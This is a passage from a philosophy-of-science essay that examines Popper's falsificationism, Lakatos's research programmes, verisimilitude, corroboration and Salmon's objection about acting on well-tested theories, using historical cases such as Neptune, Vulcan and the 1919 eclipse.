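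Popper's main example of a theory ruined in this way was Marxism. It had predicted that capitalism would collapse first in the most developed economies, and he thought events had refuted this. Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival, but they did not specify which actions they meant or what else to expect as a result.

Ad hoc assumptions are not always easy to identify. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, and found nothing. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in the direction of motion, just enough to hide the effect. In 1934 Popper used this as his example of an unsatisfactory assumption because he thought it had no testable consequences of its own. Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did, and Popper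 admitted the mistake but added that the assumption was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had raised a more general difficulty in 1906. A physicist never derives a prediction from one hypothesis alone, but also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the initial conditions and the absence of disturbances. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub> together entail *p*, and *p* is false, it follows only that at least one of these premises is false. With one theory and nine auxiliary assumptions, 1,023 combinations of false premises could account for the failure. The observation also depends on theories. A *Scientific American* article gives the example of a fossil bone, which nobody can identify and date without relying on physics, chemistry and geology. The article concludes that a failed prediction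 shows a disagreement between two sets of theories and does not falsify any particular one.

Popper accepted the logic. He wrote that often only "the scientific instinct of the investigator" suggests which assumption to change. Sometimes the structure of a theory narrows the choice, because the prediction does not depend on every part of it, and sometimes scientists can reasonably blame a new hypothesis that they have just added to a well-tested system. (Bayesians try to do better by calculating how much the failure lowers the probability of each assumption.)

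### Neptune and Vulcan

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the laws and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. Each calculated where an undiscovered planet would have to be to disturb Uranus this way. In September 1846, Johann Galle, in Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

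Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slowly from one orbit to the next. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift, and later measurements put the remainder at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier suggested that one or more unknown bodies were circling inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet cross the face of the Sun, and it became known as Vulcan. Observers searched for it for decades, often during eclipses, but never made a sighting that others could confirm.

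Some astronomers proposed a cloud of dust near the Sun instead of concluding that Newton was wrong. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall calculated that Mercury would move as observed if gravity weakened with the 2.00000016th power of the distance instead of the square, but this turned out not to fit the Moon's motion. In November 1915, Einstein accounted for the 43 arcseconds without Vulcan, using his general theory of relativity.

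Popper used Neptune as an example of a legitimate auxiliary assumption because it led to a new prediction that might have failed. Vulcan also led to such a prediction, so his rule rightly allows both, and Le Verrier could not have used it in 1859 to predict that the Vulcan hypothesis would fail. The rule also doesn't settle when to stop trying new auxiliary assumptions. Mercury's motion disagreed with the best available predictions from Newton's theory for 56 years, and few astronomers treated this as a refutation until a better theory came along. Popper did recognise that scientists keep a theory despite such a disagreement when no rival predicts better.

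### Einstein under test

Popper often presented Einstein as the model of a scientist who sincerely states what would refute his theory. Norton examined how Einstein responded when results went against him and found him much less willing to concede than Popper suggested.

In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published an early version of general relativity. That June, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated its prediction for Mercury and got only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. There is no known sign that this bothered Einstein. He kept the theory for another two years and devised an argument to excuse a different defect, that its equations did not have the same form in all coordinate systems. He replaced its basic equations in 1915, when its failures had become too many to deny, and only then found that the new version gave the right figure for Mercury.

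Einstein's 1913 theory of gravity accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory left unexplained in the motion of Mercury's perihelion. On a simple reading of Popper, Einstein should have dropped it. But 18 was an improvement on Newton's theory, and dust near the Sun might have accounted for the rest. Norton thinks Einstein was right to persist, since a new theory will not survive if its own inventor abandons it at the first difficulty. Popper wrote in 1970 that science needs some dogmatism, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. This is sensible advice, but it makes his ban on evading refutations much less definite.

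The second episode concerns special relativity. In 1925 Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, reported detecting the Earth's motion through the ether, using parts of the apparatus from the 1887 experiment. Popper later told an interviewer that Einstein had at once promised to give up his theory if the results held. Einstein did write, in a popular article of 1926, that relativity could not survive if other experiments confirmed Miller's. But he immediately added that there was "as good as no probability at all" that Miller was right, gave technical reasons, and advised his readers to bet against him.

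Einstein would have won the bet. Other experimenters failed to reproduce Miller's effect, and in 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues attributed much of it to temperature differences around the apparatus. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* Popper treats Miller's result as an effect nobody could reproduce, which under his rules falsifies nothing. This fits what physicists eventually decided, but it does not explain why Einstein was entitled to be so confident before most of the repetitions were done. He seems to have weighed the evidence and found Miller's error far more probable than his own, which is the kind of reasoning justificationists describe and Popper wanted to avoid.

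### Lakatos: judging a series of theories

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who worked with Popper at the London School of Economics, concluded that it is a mistake to judge a theory by a single failure. He rejected what he called dogmatic falsificationism, the view that observation can disprove a theory with certainty. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, Lakatos thought Popper had moved from a naive version of falsificationism to a sophisticated one but tended to confuse the two.

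In Lakatos's own version, scientists work on a series of theories that share a hard core, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change one of the auxiliary assumptions around it to produce the next theory. The series is progressive if its changes predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the changes only account for facts already known. Proposing Neptune was a progressive change. Proposing Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but the prediction failed, and after further attempts of this kind Newton's programme had made no progress on Mercury's orbit. Einstein's programme superseded it by explaining the orbit and also predicting how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers tested at the eclipse of 1919.

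Much depends on what counts as a new fact. Astronomers had known about Mercury's 43 arcseconds for decades when Einstein explained them. In 1973 Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, suggested that a fact is new to a theory if its author did not use it to construct the theory. Under this definition, Mercury counts in Einstein's favour, because he had not adjusted his equations to produce the figure. But the definition also requires a critic to know how a scientist arrived at a hypothesis before judging it. Norton finds this strange, because the same hypothesis could be acceptable or not depending on its history. He thinks any harm done by inventing a hypothesis to fit the facts should show up as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

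The philosopher Deborah Mayo sides with Lakatos in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020). She argues that people who look only at the data and the hypothesis cannot tell a good test from a poor one. For example, a curve with ten adjustable constants can be made to pass through almost any ten points. Someone who sees only the finished curve does not know whether a theory supplied the constants or a researcher chose them to fit the points. The curve could easily have missed the points only if a theory supplied the constants. Mayo seems right, although Norton could include how researchers chose the constants as part of the evidence.

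Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating research programme. Such a programme may recover, so he allowed scientists to stay with it as long as they were honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that this standard forbids nothing, because a scientist who has waited ten years can always wait a little longer. That is a fair complaint about the standard as advice to individual scientists, but the standard is still useful for judging which of two programmes has done better so far.

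### How many papers fit the model

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson studied falsification in ordinary research papers, whereas philosophers had mostly argued about it from a few famous cases in physics and astronomy. For *Falsificationism Falsified* (2006), he asked the same series of questions about each of the 70 contributions that *Nature* published in 2000 as "articles", the journal's highest category. *Falsification* (Berezow, 2016) gives the results. In 49 of the papers, the researchers were not testing a hypothesis. Much of this work is exploratory, such as sequencing a gene or finding the structure of a protein. Of the 21 papers that did test a hypothesis, only two tested one that was easier to falsify than to verify, and the researchers falsified it in only one of those two. That was the only paper of the 70 that followed what Hansson called the falsificationist recipe.

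In *Is Falsification Falsifiable?*, the mathematician Ulf Persson (2016) replied that Hansson had taken Popper too literally and that one can read the same papers as complying fully with falsification. Popper held that theories guide all observation, so he would not have accepted that people who sequence a gene have no hypotheses in mind. But if every possible paper complies, the claim that science works by falsification is not itself falsifiable, and Popper's followers should not want to defend it that way.

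A better reply is that counting individual papers misses many refutations. Journals prefer positive findings, so many of the conjectures that researchers refute never appear in print. Other people also do much of the testing after publication. For example, one of the *Nature* papers from 2000 that Hansson cites reported superconductivity at 52 kelvin in a form of carbon. The journal retracted it in 2003, after other laboratories had failed to reproduce work by its lead author, Jan Hendrik Schön, and an investigation had found that he had fabricated data.

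Even so, the count is good evidence that most scientists do not spend their time trying to refute universal laws. Popper can say that he was recommending a method, not describing one, in which case no survey could prove him wrong. Norton answers that scientists have known about the recommendation for decades, mostly ignored it, and do not seem to have suffered.

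## Certainty against content: why inquiry stays open

Popper did not expect most bold theories to be true. The more a claim rules out, the more ways it can turn out wrong, so a theory that is easy to refute is also improbable. He thought scientists should want such theories anyway.

A claim cannot become more probable when we add content to it. If *a* is true, then *b* is either true or false, so P(*a*) = P(*a* and *b*) + P(*a* and not-*b*). No probability is negative, so P(*a* and *b*) ≤ P(*a*). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper measured the content of a hypothesis *h* by its improbability, which we can write as 1 − P(*h*), so a claim's probability falls by as much as its content rises.

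Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack. "It is red" has a probability of 1/2 and a content of 0.50, "it is a heart" has a probability of 1/4 and a content of 0.75, and "it is the queen of hearts" has 1/52 and 0.98. Each claim entails the one before it. A player who cared only about being right would choose the first or, better still, "it is red or it is not", which has a probability of 1 and no content.

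Popper concluded that seeking high probability would reward people for saying little. An astronomer who wanted probability above all would prefer "planets move in some sort of curve" to Kepler's ellipses. Science aims at informative truths, and these are improbable before anyone tests them. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, cites the discoveries of Neptune and electromagnetic waves as successful predictions that had been very unlikely given earlier knowledge.

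This is part of the background to a rule in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*: "The game of science is, in principle, without end." In Popper's view, anyone who decides that a scientific statement needs no more tests, and counts it as finally verified, has retired from the game. One reason is that no number of tests can verify a theory. Another is that a theory that has passed every test may still give way to one that explains more. Popper described science as moving from problem to problem, and thought a theory's most lasting contribution is the new problems it raises.

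### Weighing error against information

Popper's argument shows that nobody should want probability alone, not that probability is worthless. Someone shopping for a car would spend the least by not buying one, but that is no reason to ignore the price.

The American philosopher William James had described a similar choice in 1896. As *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) recounts, he gave inquirers two commandments, to believe truth and to shun error. People who weigh them differently will manage their beliefs differently. Someone who leaves a question open avoids error but risks missing the truth.

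The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* makes this exact in the simplest way, by assigning a reward to believing a truth and a penalty to believing a falsehood. If the penalty is four times the reward, believing a claim has positive expected value only when its probability is above 0.8. But this rule gives the same reward for believing a tautology as for believing a discovery.

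Isaac Levi, another American philosopher, gave information a value of its own in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (3)* (2014) states a version of his rule, in which the value of accepting *h* on evidence *e* is P(*h*|*e*) − *q* × P(*h*). The first term is the probability of *h* given the evidence. The second is a penalty for saying little, since a less informative hypothesis has a higher prior probability. The number *q* is how much risk of error a person will accept for the sake of information, so at *q* = 0 only the first term counts.

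Suppose a player glimpses the card in a mirror and is now 98 per cent sure that it is red, 90 per cent sure that it is a heart, and 60 per cent sure that it is the queen of hearts. The rule gives these values:

| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Value if *q* = 0.1 | Value if *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or not red | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Red | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Heart | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
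| Queen of hearts | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

A cautious player, with *q* = 0.1, should say only that the card is red, while a bolder one should say that it is a heart. Neither should assert the tautology, which Popper thought the pursuit of probability must lead to.

The table also illustrates the Bayesian reply to Popper. A claim's content depends on its prior probability, before the evidence comes in, so a claim with high content can still end up with a high posterior probability. "It is the queen of hearts", for example, rose from 2 per cent to 60. A Bayesian can therefore want bold hypotheses that evidence later makes probable, which is roughly what most scientists would say they want. The trade-off remains, because on any given evidence the stronger claim is never more probable than the weaker one, but good evidence makes the loss of probability much smaller. Popper also argued that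 a universal law has probability zero whatever the evidence, and if he is right, the Bayesian reply works for claims about cards but not for universal laws.

Levi's rule also leaves the difficulty of how to choose *q*. Carl Hempel had insisted in 1960 that the values in such a calculation must be purely scientific, which excludes wanting a hypothesis to be true or profiting from it. Even so, two honest scientists with the same evidence could accept different conclusions. *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2022) argues that attitudes to error also bear on the choice of priors, which would mean the two could disagree about those as well. Popper does not obviously avoid this difficulty, because his preference for bold theories is also a view about how much error is worth risking, which he never quantified.

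### Closeness to the truth

If scientists prefer improbable theories and keep refuting them, they may only be replacing one false theory with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes this as the depressing side of Popper's early work, in which the only progress seemed to be learning that yet another theory was false.

Some false claims are closer to the truth than others. There are eight planets in the solar system, so "there are nine" is false, but much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion". Popper wanted to be able to rank false theories in this way, and he called a theory's closeness to the truth its verisimilitude. He compared the truth to a summit hidden in cloud. Climbers may not be able to tell when they have reached it, though an overhanging wall can show them that they haven't.

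Popper defined a theory's truth content as the set of its true logical consequences, and its falsity content as the set of its false ones. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A has all of B's true consequences and no false consequences that B lacks, and also either has an extra true consequence or lacks one of B's false ones. Among true theories, this sensibly ranks the one with more content as closer. Popper mainly wanted the definition for comparing false theories, so that Einstein's theory could be an advance on Newton's even if both were wrong.

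In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition of truthlikeness, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani 2022) gives the proof in two parts.

1. Suppose A and B are both false, and A has a true consequence *a* that B lacks. Because A is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. Then "*a* and *f*" is a false consequence of A. It does not follow from B, because B would then entail *a*. So A cannot gain a truth without gaining a falsehood.
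2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks, and let *f* again be a false consequence of A. The statement "if *f* then *g*" is true in logic, simply because *f* is false. It follows from B, which entails *g*. It does not follow from A, because A entails *f* and would then entail *g* too. So A cannot shed a falsehood without losing a truth.

For example, someone who believes that there are nine planets may learn that the Earth has one moon. The new belief is true, but together with the old one it implies the false claim that there are nine planets and the Earth has one moon.

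Popper admitted the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that closeness to the truth might make sense only relative to particular problems, and said that the idea was useful for comparing theories even without a formal definition. This fairly defends the everyday notion, which nobody had refuted, but it leaves his account of progress resting on intuition.

One repair, which tempted Popper, was to compare theories only by their true consequences. This makes progress too easy, because any addition that strengthens a false theory gives it more true consequences. "There are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would then be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". Other philosophers count only relevant consequences, which removes trivial combinations like the green cheese example, but they then need a rule for deciding which consequences are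 relevant.

Tichý proposed measuring a claim's closeness to the truth by counting its mistakes. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, and "cold, dry and still" contains three, so the first is closer. For vaguer claims, one can average the mistakes over all the possibilities they leave open. A tautology leaves open all eight kinds of weather, which average 1.5 mistakes, so a false claim with only one mistake is closer to the truth. That seems right, since a slightly wrong forecast is more useful than an empty one.

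Miller objected that the count of mistakes depends on vocabulary. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true description is now "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan". "Cold, rainy and windy" becomes "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", with three mistakes, while "cold, dry and still" becomes "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan", with only one. The ranking has reversed, although the weather has not changed. The problem resembles Goodman's with "grue", and the usual answer to both is that words like "rainy" pick out real features of the world and words like "Minnesotan" do not. That answer is reasonable, but it requires some idea of which features are real before anyone can judge progress.

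Even a perfect definition of closeness to the truth would not show scientists whether they were getting closer. Someone who believes that the number of planets is either 7 or 100, and then correctly learns that it is more than 7, will conclude that there are 100, which is further from the truth than the original belief. The Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed estimating closeness by working out how close a theory would be under each possible state of the world, multiplying each figure by the probability of that state on the evidence, and adding up the results. This lets people have evidence about progress, but it requires the probabilities that Popper refused to give to theories.

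Philosophers are still working on the problem. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, doubts that any single formula will fit every case. If a house contains 90 human legs and everyone in it has two, then 94 seems a better guess than 91, although 91 is closer. Mărginean wants to combine closeness with the Brier score, which penalises people by the square of the gap between the probability they gave a claim and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Graham Oddie had argued that such scores cannot reflect closeness to the truth. Mărginean responds by restricting which claims enter the score and giving up one of the principles in Oddie's proof.

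Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, scores each of a theory's testable claims by how far it differs from the value the evidence supports, then averages the scores. Three claims that score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 average 0.70. If the third matters twice as much as each of the others, the average falls to 0.58. Because the method counts each elementary claim once, the extra conjunctions in the 1974 proof don't affect the result. Someone still has to choose the claims, scales and weights, and Romero accepts that there is no unique way to do so. On this account, science progresses by doing better on the problems that matter, and nobody has to show that it is converging on a final truth. This is close to what Popper suggested after his own definition failed, except that Romero lets evidence support the scores.

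### Treating results as final

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. A working machine would refute the law of conservation of energy, so by Popper's rule that scientific statements always remain open to testing, the academicians seem to have stopped doing science on this question. Scientists still declare questions closed. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet, a conclusion Popper would have called provisional.

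Calling a scientific result provisional and calling the question closed conflict less than they seem to. "Provisional" in Popper's sense means that the evidence does not logically exclude error, which is equally true of every scientific result. People who call a question closed usually mean that more work on it would be a waste of time, and how true that is varies greatly from one result to another.

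Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good proved that doing a free experiment before making a decision never has a lower expected value than deciding at once, and has a higher one if some possible result would change the decision. But evidence is seldom free, and the academicians could reasonably expect that the next design would take up an afternoon and change nothing. Miller points out that the theorem does not explain research on which no decision depends. Governments spent billions looking for the Higgs boson mainly because people wanted to know whether it existed.

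The argument for keeping inquiry open is that people who close a question may be unable to notice that they were wrong. Popper warned against defending a successful theory until someone conclusively disproves it, because defenders can always explain a bad result away, as Newton's supporters often did in resisting Einstein. Even with a good method, people may not know when they have stopped making errors. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that for some sets of hypotheses about an average, a computer can follow a procedure of guessing and revising that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. For other sets, no such procedure exists. Even when one exists, the guarantee does not identify which error was the last.

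Bayesians can keep every question open and still say that some are more open than others. Bayes' theorem can never lower a probability of exactly 1, so Bayesians have good reason not to give a hypothesis that probability. A high probability below 1 can still be brought down, but the closer it is to 1, the more evidence that takes. Suppose an observation is 100 times as probable if a hypothesis is false as if it is true. It will reduce a probability of 0.9 to about 0.08, but a probability of 0.9999 only to about 0.99. A second such observation would reduce the latter to about 0.5, and a third to about 0.01.

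Popper cannot use these numbers, but his method also treats results unequally. Scientists have to take some background knowledge for granted in any test, and they question it only when it seems to be causing trouble. Under his second rule for the game of science, they may drop an untested guess freely, but they need a good reason to drop a hypothesis that has stood up to tests, such as a failed prediction or a more testable replacement.

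The trade-off between content and probability also explains some of the difference. Results that scientists treat as closed are often modest. Newton's theory turned out to be wrong as an exact law for all bodies everywhere, but the much weaker claim that it predicts the paths of most planets very accurately has survived. Popper could accept this as a description of what scientists do. But he denied that passing tests makes a hypothesis any more probable, so he needed another explanation of why a hypothesis that has passed them deserves better treatment than an untested one.

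## Corroboration, and whether it can guide action

Popper thought that a hypothesis that has passed tests deserves better treatment because it is better corroborated. He used "degree of corroboration" to mean a report on how severely scientists have tested a hypothesis and how well it has done. He compared this to grading students who have taken both easy and difficult exams. A hypothesis's degree of corroboration covers only its past performance, and critics have pressed Popper's followers for decades to explain why anyone should consult it when deciding what to do.

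### Severe tests

An observation can agree with a theory without testing it. "All swans are white" means the same as "anything that is not white is not a swan", so a red shoe agrees with it just as a white swan does. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper counts an observation in a theory's favour only if it results from a genuine attempt to refute the theory. Suppose birdwatchers have good reason to think that a dark shape on a pond is a black swan. If they row out and find a cormorant, the theory that all swans are white has survived a test.

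A test is severe to the extent that the theory was likely to fail it, given the background knowledge assumed in the test. A fortune-teller who promises a young woman that she will soon meet an interesting young man risks very little. James Challis observed Neptune before Galle did, but it did not seem to move, so he took it for a star. An unknown faint star in that part of the sky was quite likely anyway, so the sighting did not corroborate Newton's theory. By contrast, a planet there would have been very unlikely if Adams and Le Verrier had been wrong.

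The best-known severe test, which made Einstein famous, was of general relativity's prediction that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. If light falls towards the Sun as Newton's law would suggest, and space is not curved, the figure is 0.87. Astronomers also considered a third possibility, that light does not bend at all. To test these predictions, they had to photograph stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and compare their positions with photographs taken at night some months earlier or later. British teams did this on 29 May 1919 at Sobral in Brazil and on the island of Principe, off West Africa. History of Information, a reference website, gives their results as 1.98 ± 0.12 arcseconds at Sobral and 1.61 ± 0.3 at Principe. The Sobral figure is almost two margins of error from Einstein's value and more than nine from the Newtonian one.

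Photographs from the Sobral team's second telescope gave a result close to the Newtonian value, but the astronomers discarded them as defective. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these photographs were as good as the others and that Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe team, had been biased. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the original analysis was sound and the 1980 one was not. The decision to discard the photographs was also not Eddington's, since, as *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains, Frank Dyson's staff at Greenwich analysed them. Dyson remained worried about hidden errors until the 1922 eclipse gave a similar result.

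Popper thought the prediction especially risky because nobody had thought of the effect before. He later conceded in a note that Johann von Soldner had calculated the bending of light at the start of the nineteenth century. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) reports that Henry Cavendish had done so even earlier, and that Einstein predicted half the final figure in 1911 and doubled it in 1915. Astronomers tried to measure the effect at eclipses in 1912 and 1914, and a successful measurement could have refuted Einstein's 1911 prediction. The 1919 test was still severe, because no earlier theory gave a reason to expect 1.75 arcseconds.

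### Popper's formula

Popper turned this idea into a formula, in which *h* is the theory and *e* is the result of the test:

C(*h*,*e*) = [P(*e*|*h*) − P(*e*)] / [P(*e*|*h*) − P(*e* and *h*) + P(*e*)]

Here P(*e*) is the probability of the result on background knowledge alone. The numerator measures how much more probable the theory makes the result. Popper chose the denominator, which has no meaning of its own, because it keeps the scores between −1 and 1 and gives every refuted theory −1.

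Suppose a bold theory has P(*h*) = 0.01 and entails the result, so that P(*e*|*h*) = 1 and P(*e* and *h*) = 0.01. If the result was unexpected, with P(*e*) = 0.1, the theory's corroboration score is 0.9/1.09, or about 0.83. If the result was expected, with P(*e*) = 0.9, the score is 0.1/1.89, or about 0.05. Although the theory entails the result in both cases, only the unexpected result corroborates it much.

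Popper's degrees of corroboration are not probabilities. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism entails Augustin-Jean Fresnel's earlier wave theory of light and adds to it, so it cannot be more probable than Fresnel's. But physicists can test Maxwell's theory in more ways, and it has passed more tests, so Popper gives it the higher degree of corroboration. He doubted that the exact numbers would have much practical use. He meant his formula to show that his idea was consistent and that corroboration does not obey the rules of probability.

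However, Popper's formula does not do everything he wanted. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, points out that if two theories predict the same result equally well, the formula favours the one that was more probable beforehand, which on Popper's view is the one with less content. With P(*e*) = 0.1 as before, a theory with a prior of 0.05 scores 0.86, while a bolder one with a prior of 0.01 scores 0.83. The highest score a theory can reach is 1 − P(*h*), so bolder theories have a higher maximum, but they can benefit from it only by making more surprising predictions.

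Changing the formula so that it directly rewards content causes a different problem. Someone could add to the wave theory of light the claim that the chicken came before the egg. The combined theory has more content, but experiments on light have not tested the addition, so the addition should not improve the score. Sprenger proved that no formula using only P(*h*), P(*e*) and P(*e*|*h*) can meet three reasonable demands at once: that it ignore irrelevant evidence, never reward irrelevant additions, and at least sometimes favour the more informative of two equally successful theories.

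*Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) argues that Popper's formula for corroboration is unusable if universal laws have a probability of zero, as he held, and that his measure of content has a similar problem. Content is 1 − P(*h*), which would then equal 1 for every law, so it could not show that one law says more than another. These are serious faults in the formulas, but they leave the informal idea of corroboration intact, since physicists can agree that the 1919 eclipse was a hard test without putting a number on it.

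### Salmon's dilemma

In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) raised an objection that applies with or without the formula. He begins with a physicist on an aeroplane who bet a stewardess that a boy's helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. She expected it to move back, like everything else in the cabin, and lost a miniature bottle of Scotch. Her false prediction was as useful for testing her theory as a true one would have been, but it was worthless as a bet. People who act on a prediction need it to be true, so a good reason to test a theory may be no reason to bet on it.

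Salmon's argument runs as follows:

1. Reports of past observations entail nothing about the future. To predict anything, we have to combine them with a general theory.
2. Popper tells us not to use theories that observation has refuted. But infinitely many unrefuted theories remain, and they give conflicting predictions.
3. To predict rationally, we therefore need a reason to choose one unrefuted theory over another. Popper's reason is that one is better corroborated.
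4. Corroboration is a report on past performance. Popper insisted that "it could not be used to predict future performance".
5. If he was right about that, corroboration gives us no reason to act on one theory instead of another. If he was wrong, and past success does tell us something about future success, then science uses induction after all.

Suppose a woman on the tenth floor wants to reach the street just after midnight and has to choose between the lift and the window. The usual law is that unsupported bodies fall and hit the ground hard. A rival law is that they do so until midnight tonight and drift down gently after that. Both laws agree with every experiment so far. If their priors are 0.01 and 0.001, and the prior probability of the evidence was 0.1, Popper's formula gives them corroboration scores of 0.83 and 0.82. The difference comes entirely from the priors, and Popper denies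 that either score indicates anything about what will happen after midnight.

Norton adds that the problem affects corroboration itself. To call a prediction risky, we have to know what we should have expected without the new theory, and that expectation is already a rational prediction. Popper could answer that in 1919 nobody needed to predict anything, only to deduce what the older theories implied. This answer works where an older theory contradicts the new prediction, but it is less convincing where the older theories imply nothing either way and people judge a result unlikely.

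### Nothing better to go on

Watkins replied to an earlier version of the argument by imagining someone who must act on one of two conflicting hypotheses and has equal amounts to gain or lose on each. It would be rational to choose the better corroborated one, Watkins said, "since he has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the person has plenty else to go on, and could toss a coin or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters in it. Watkins must have meant that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, but this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what Salmon had asked him to show. Watkins was still working on the problem in 1983, as he recalls in *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction*.

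Popper replies by distinguishing between relying on a theory and preferring it. He says we should not rely on any theory, because nobody can show that any theory is true. But we have to choose, and it is rational to prefer the best-tested theory, since nothing is more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon objects that critical discussion may identify the best explanation, but Popper has said that it does not identify the theory likely to predict best. And if no method of prediction is justified, then none is more rational than any other, and a believer in fortune cookies can make the same claim for them that Popper makes for critical discussion.

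Popper then tried leaving out the choice of theory. He said people should consider only proposals for action and adopt one that survives criticism. He argued that critics will naturally use the best-tested theories, so a proposal that ignores those theories will not survive. To the question of why critics should use those theories and not, say, phrenology, he answered that one should adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism. But the same question arises about the methods, because it is also only a fact about the past that they have withstood criticism so far.

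Popper also objected that Salmon had confused theories, which make predictions, with statements about their corroboration, which do not. Salmon accepted the distinction but thought it did not help Popper. The request "No smoking, please" predicts nothing either, yet it affects what people do. The rule "act on the best corroborated theory" likewise affects which predictions people trust, so someone has to explain why it is better than the opposite rule. Popper had even written that corroboration statements "motivate and justify" our preferences, and Salmon disputed only the claim that they justify them.

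Salmon suspected that Popper's confidence came from his realism, since Popper thought that anyone who believes in an external world must believe that it contains regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a blog post by a defender of Popper, answers that this belief is only a conjecture and does not mean that observations imply anything about the future. That seems right, but it also means that the belief cannot help the woman on the tenth floor. The claim that regularities exist does not identify them, and even a law that changes at midnight would count as a kind of regularity.

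Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, thinks Popper should never have advised us to act on the best-tested theory. A scientist who tries to refute that theory acts against it, because she is trying to do something it rules out, and Popper considers this rational. Frederick also cites Thomas Edison, who made his electric light although scientific opinion was that it was impossible. He concludes that reason permits us to act either on the best-tested theory or against it.

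This is more consistent than Popper's own position, but it has a serious drawback. Frederick remarks that someone who wants to refute the law of falling bodies can find other ways than jumping out of a tenth-storey window. That is true, but the only reason to look for other ways is that the law will probably hold, and Frederick says nobody has grounds for thinking so.

### Reasonable beliefs without justified contents

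Musgrave's reply relies on his distinction between a reason to believe something and a reason for the thing believed. Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, illustrates the difference with false beliefs. People who try hard to find fault with a view and fail are reasonable to believe it for the time being. If they later discover it was false, they should say they were mistaken, but not that they were unreasonable. Justificationism, as Musgrave uses the term, is the assumption that a reason for believing a claim must show that the claim is true or probable.

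In *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* (2004), Musgrave uses this distinction against Hume. He accepts that induction is invalid but denies that it is reasonable to believe only what one can justify. He thinks critics who say that Popper must be covertly relying on induction are themselves tacitly assuming that requirement. He also agrees with the philosopher Volker Gadenne that someone who rejects every kind of justification, including the justification of believing, is a sceptic.

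On this view, the woman may reasonably believe the lift is safer, because that belief has survived criticism and the belief in drifting has not. It is debatable whether it has survived better, since both laws fit every test, but she can at least object that the change at midnight is arbitrary and explains nothing. Musgrave can therefore say that she behaves reasonably, but not that she is more likely to arrive unhurt than someone who reasonably believes the opposite. He also thinks people can reasonably believe all sorts of things, since he accepts that a student with a very bad logic teacher may reasonably believe that an invalid form of argument is valid.

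Musgrave's principle, that surviving criticism makes it reasonable to believe a theory, works much like a principle of induction. People use it to move from a theory's record to an expectation about the future, and nobody can prove that it will serve them well. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, argues that critical rationalism must either offer no solution, as Miller does, or become a form of induction, as Musgrave's version does. Musgrave would reject the label because his principle does not make any theory more probable. But someone deciding what to do would usually make the same choice under either principle.

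### Acting on what survives criticism

Miller adopts and develops Popper's second reply. He argues that people think of things to do and use theories to eliminate those that will not work, so it is mistaken to think that they act on theories. Conservation of energy, for instance, rules out some of an engineer's designs but does not specify what she should build. On this view, if only one proposal survives, nobody needs to show that it will succeed.

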